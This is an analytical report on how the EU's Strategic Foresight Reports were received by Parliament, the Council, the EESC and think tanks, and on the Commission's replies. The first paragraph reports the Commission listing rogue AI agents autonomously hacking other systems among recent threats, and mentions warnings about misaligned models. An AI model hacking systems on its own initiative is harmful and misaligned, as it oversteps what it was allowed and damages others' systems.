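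The introduction to the 2027 work programme comes closest to repeating the foresight report's warnings. In it, the European Commission listed "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" among recent threats, alongside Russian attacks and wildfires, and said Europe had "witnessed" the hacking. The Commission had warned about both AI's cyber capabilities and misaligned models in the foresight report fourteen months earlier, but did not mention this in the introduction.

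## How did Parliament, the Council and outside observers receive the reports?

The Commission addresses its Strategic Foresight Reports to the European Parliament and the Council, which amend and adopt EU laws, but neither usually gives a formal reply. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, workers and civil society groups, does reply, and in March 2026 it criticised the 2025 edition for staying too close to what the EU was already doing. Several think-tank critics complain instead that foresight of any kind seldom reaches decision-makers.

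### Parliament and the Council

Parliament and the Council "do not typically take positions on such reports", Damen (2025) wrote in *Strategic Foresight Report 2025*, a summary for Parliament's research service. There may be exceptions, since a resolution on better regulation or AI could include a foresight report in its opening list of documents that Parliament has taken into account. Such a mention would be no stronger evidence of influence than a citation in a Commission paper.

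The lack of a formal position matters most for the AI Act, which the 2021 edition could have influenced only through amendments by Parliament and the Council. Members who must debate and vote on a report have a reason to read it, and may remember its arguments when they amend a law. Without a vote, the report's influence depended on individual members or their staff happening to read it.

Damen also found the eight areas for action in the 2025 edition "more like a political agenda" than a study of possible futures. They echo von der Leyen's guidelines for her second term and the strategic agenda of the EU's national leaders, as readers can confirm by comparing the documents. Damen's judgement covers only the 2025 edition, however, and the 2021 report was based on a full foresight study.

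Damen suggested that Parliament might start taking positions, drawing on how national parliaments use foresight. Parliament would be a sensible place to discuss scenarios, since they raise the political question of which future people want. For now its involvement is looser. According to the European Commission's *Strategic foresight* page, Parliament hosts an annual conference with the Commission through ESPAS, the EU institutions' joint foresight body. A conference can spread ideas, but it doesn't show what Parliament thought of a particular report.

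The Council's written record on the 2021 report is short. The Commission adopted the report on 8 September, and the Council received it the next day. On 10 September the Council sent it to the national delegations with a one-sentence cover note that the document was attached, with no request for ministers to discuss it. This is a routine way to circulate Commission documents, so it does not show whether governments were interested in the report.

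The Austrian parliament's records include a copy of that note and an earlier entry, *EU-wide Foresight Network/2021 Strategic Foresight Report* (2021). On 9 September the Federal Chancellery in Vienna sent the parliament a document covering the network of "Ministers for the Future", the new report and the JRC's study of autonomy. The report therefore reached at least one national parliament within two days of its adoption. The parliament filed the document under reports and results of consultations. The entry contains no account of a debate and does not show whether any member read the report.

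National governments have more chance to discuss foresight in the ministers' network than through a cover note. Senior officials meet at least twice a year to prepare the ministers' meetings, follow up on their conclusions and run thematic working groups. But the ministers' meetings are informal and do not negotiate legislation. A Minister for the Future convinced by the Commission's argument about AI would still have to persuade the colleagues negotiating the AI Act.

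### The EESC's opinion on the 2025 edition

The EESC adopted its opinion, *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* (2026), on 18 March 2026 by 184 votes to none, with three abstentions. The opinion welcomed the Commission's report but called it "too close to existing political trajectories" and "largely non-disruptive". Damen had made much the same point five months earlier.

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) objected mainly to the method. The Commission had built the report on megatrends, which the EESC described as essentially extrapolations of developments already under way, such as an ageing population. Extrapolation can miss sudden breaks. The Commission had also described desirable outcomes for 2040 without considering futures in which its policies might fail. The EESC wanted a small set of contrasting scenarios, for instance one optimistic, one pessimistic and one highly disruptive,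 each combining several disruptions.

The EESC then wanted the Commission to test its proposals against the worst of these scenarios. For example, it said the Commission should test its policy on technological sovereignty against unlikely but serious events, such as "climate despair" and the emergence of a "tech titan". It did not define either term, but the Commission might, for instance, check whether a European cloud would still be worth its cost if a single company came to control most of the world's computing power. A policy that made sense only while several suppliers were competing would need a fallback.

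The EESC also asked the Commission to explain how it had reached its conclusions:

- how it identified and challenged its core assumptions;
- which tools it used to study how trends, risks and opportunities interact;
- how it constructed the major scenarios;
- how it tested policy options against them.

The EESC wanted this record so that others could check how rigorous the process was. It would also help people measure the reports' influence. If the Commission recorded that it had dropped or changed an option after a stress test, they would have a specific decision to examine, which they have lacked so far.

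On technology, the EESC complained that the Commission had not explicitly acknowledged that the EU was falling behind its competitors in some areas. It thought the Commission had discussed the risks of new technologies but had not adequately addressed the risk that Europe would fail to develop them and bring them to market. It also thought the Commission had not sufficiently explored whether EU regulation sometimes pushes innovators to move abroad.

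This criticism is fair, although the Commission did warn in the same report about the EU's dependence on American cloud companies. Such dependence is a likely result of falling behind, but readers would not learn from the warning where the EU lagged or why. The Commission had been blunter in its 2021 report, where it wrote that the EU trailed its competitors in private investment in research, and that since 2014 its innovation performance had worsened relative to the United States, China, Japan and South Korea. It also named the United States, Japan and China as the leaders in key quantum technologies.

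The vote carries some weight because employers and trade unions often want different things from EU policy, but the opinion offers something to nearly every group, with points on small businesses, social rights, labour migration, capital markets and biodiversity. Members asked for common EU-wide measures of resilience but warned that these could create too much reporting. They based their criticism on their reading of the report and gave no example of an EU policy that had failed because nobody had tested it against a scenario.

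The opinion is also of limited use for judging how the report treats AI. The EESC mentioned AI by name only once, when it suggested testing whether the EU's administration could cope with using AI in regulatory and executive work. It did not comment on the Commission's warnings about misaligned AI or its call for international governance of superintelligence.

### The Commission's reply

The European Commission's written follow-up, *Strategic Foresight Report 2025* (2026), has the same title as the EESC's opinion and answers its recommendations in groups. The Commission neither disputed nor conceded that the 2025 edition was too close to existing policy.

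| The EESC's request | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Use contrasting scenarios to stress-test policies | From 2026, the foresight process behind the reports will explore alternative scenarios. |
| Create a permanent way for the EESC to contribute | The Commission welcomed the EESC's efforts and listed its existing consultations. |
| Develop common measures of resilience | The Commission agreed that indicators matter, and cited its work on measuring wellbeing and a proposed index of fairness between generations. |
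| Set out ways to close technology gaps, and examine whether regulation drives innovation abroad | The Commission "takes note". |
| Run a joint foresight exercise for all EU institutions | The Commission agreed that close cooperation is important and pointed to ESPAS, which publishes a report on global trends every five years. |

The Commission gave its weakest answer on technology. It responded to six recommendations together, on subjects from capital markets to biodiversity, and said only that the report analyses the EU's main challenges and lists areas for action. It did not say whether the next edition would cover the EU's technology gaps.

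Timing limited what the opinion could achieve. The Commission requested it on 14 January 2026, four months after publishing the report and three months after adopting the work programme that the report might have informed. The public call for evidence on the next edition closed eight days after the request. In its opinion on the 2022 edition, the EESC had already asked for more involvement "from the very beginning". In 2026 its rapporteur, Philip von Brockdorff, said the EESC could contribute "at all stages, rather than only at the end", according to an EESC news item.

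The Commission did invite the EESC to include ideas for the upcoming foresight report in future opinions, so that a response to one edition could help shape the next. This would take almost no effort, and it might increase the EESC's influence more than a permanent mechanism that the two institutions would first have to negotiate.

### Think tanks and academics

The European Policy Centre (EPC), a Brussels think tank, has argued for several years that the EU makes too little use of the foresight it produces. In the EPC's *From foresight to forethought*, written after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Fabian Zuleeg and Ricardo Borges de Castro wrote that governments often use foresight to identify risks but never turn the results into policies or plans. They called the missing step "forethought", meaning working out what to do now to prevent a future problem.

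They wanted the EU to link its foresight staff closely to political leaders while leaving the staff free to contradict those leaders. They also proposed judging foresight by the actions people take because of it and by how far those actions reduce the risks. This is very hard to do, as they partly admit, because foresight might succeed best when it prevents a crisis, and nobody can easily count the crises that did not happen. A study of the reports' influence would need measures close to these.

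Their main evidence is that the pandemic and the invasion caught EU decision-makers unprepared. Neither case shows that leaders ignored a good foresight report. The pandemic began before the first edition was published. The 2021 edition came out five months before the invasion, and in its chapter on global trends the Commission predicted "continued tensions and adverse competition (including from China and Russia)". That warning was too vague for anyone to use to prepare for a war. A closer link between the foresight staff and the President would have brought it to her sooner but would not have made it more specific.

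The EPC's *The new Commission needs better mechanisms to anticipate the crises to come* (2024) deals more directly with the annual reports. Its author advised the European Political Strategy Centre, the Commission's former in-house think tank, on foresight from 2017 to 2020. The commentary credits von der Leyen with appointing a vice-president for foresight, creating foresight networks and starting the yearly report. It also warns that in a large institution foresight can turn into a checklist, or "just another process".

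The author blamed this partly on where the work takes place. The author considered the brainpower of the JRC, which did much of the work supporting Šefčovič, "unparalleled", but thought it lacked agility and political sense and sat too far from the top floors of the Berlaymont, the Commission's headquarters. The author proposed a "Strategic Futures and Priorities Directorate" attached to the Secretariat-General and the President's office. Its head would be an outsider with direct access to the President and a permanent seat at the commissioners' meetings. The author acknowledged that it could still fall into turf wars or groupthink.

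The author has seen the system from inside, so this testimony deserves more weight than an outsider's impression. But the author also has a stake in the matter, having worked for a unit that the Commission later dismantled and now proposing a stronger version of it that would fund work with independent think tanks. The author doesn't identify any decision on AI, chips or anything else that would have been different if the JRC had been closer to the President.

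Borges de Castro repeated the general criticism at the Greek think tank ELIAMEP, with another foresight specialist, Leopold Schmertzing. They wrote that foresight had "not sufficiently permeated" EU policymaking and, especially, national policymaking. The agreement between the EPC and ELIAMEP is weaker evidence than it looks, because Borges de Castro helped to write for both. The EPC returned to the subject in 2026 with *Forethought revisited: How Europe can prepare for the future*.

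The EPC's remedy could worsen the problem the EESC raised, because foresight staff who work next to the President may find it harder to write a report that departs from her programme. To avoid this, the EPC commentary on the new Commission proposes that leaders should tolerate the unit without embracing it. That principle would be hard to guarantee, since the President can ignore the unit or cut its budget. The 2025 edition suggests that closeness to the political agenda does not help if the report adds little to it.

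Some observers supported the use of foresight. In the Euronews opinion piece *Is the EU about to take a step backwards in evidence-based policymaking?*, published in April 2024, Dirth and Mikkelsen (2024) argued that an uncertain world called for more use of foresight methods. They feared that the EU would retreat from foresight. The Commission published no annual report that year but resumed in 2025, so the gap looks more like the effect of a change of Commission than the start of a retreat.

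The academic article *Embedding the Future in the European Union* describes the EU's efforts to govern with the future in mind as "multi-level yet fragmented". This description fits the separate arrangements in the Commission, the Council and the ministers' network. However, the judgement concerns how the EU organises foresight, and even a fragmented system could change a particular law.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, tried to influence the 2025 report before the Commission wrote it. In its *Response to the European Commission’s call for evidence* (2025), it said the EU should develop "safe and trustworthy AI within a rules-based framework", put more money into enforcing its technology laws, and protect democracy at home between elections as well as against foreign interference.

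The Commission called for safe AI in the 2025 report, but this was already EU policy, so the match is not evidence that the submission had any effect. The submission's point about enforcement would be a better one to trace. A law such as the AI Act achieves little if regulators lack the staff to apply it, but foresight reports more naturally recommend new initiatives than money for existing ones.

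### The promised scenarios and the 2026 edition

Before the EESC complained about method, the Commission had already called the 2025 edition transitional and promised fuller methods from 2026. In the same report, it nevertheless described the series as "instrumental" in bringing foresight into policymaking.

Whether this will satisfy the critics depends on how the Commission uses the scenarios. The EESC had asked it to test policies against alternative futures. In its reply, the Commission promised to explore such futures but did not mention testing policies against them, so it could describe several scenarios in detail without assessing how existing policies would fare in any of them.

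The promise could also disappoint if the Commission repeats its approach to the 2021 edition, when the JRC's scenarios appeared in its own long study rather than in the communication. The Commission would have kept its word, but ministers and members of Parliament who read only the communication would hardly notice.

The next edition is to be about how the EU can shape its long-term role in the world. The Commission announced it on 11 December 2025 and took comments until 22 January 2026, according to Europalov's *Strategisk fremsynsrapport 2026 for EUs politikkutvikling* (2025), a page on a Norwegian website that follows EU legislation. The Commission promised a "fresh and comprehensive foresight analysis" of geopolitics and areas for action. Its short description of the report does not mention AI.

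No 2026 edition appears to have been published by early December 2026, so its treatment of AI remains unknown. The Commission has already issued its 2027 work programme. If the report is still to come, its published version could inform the 2028 programme at the earliest.
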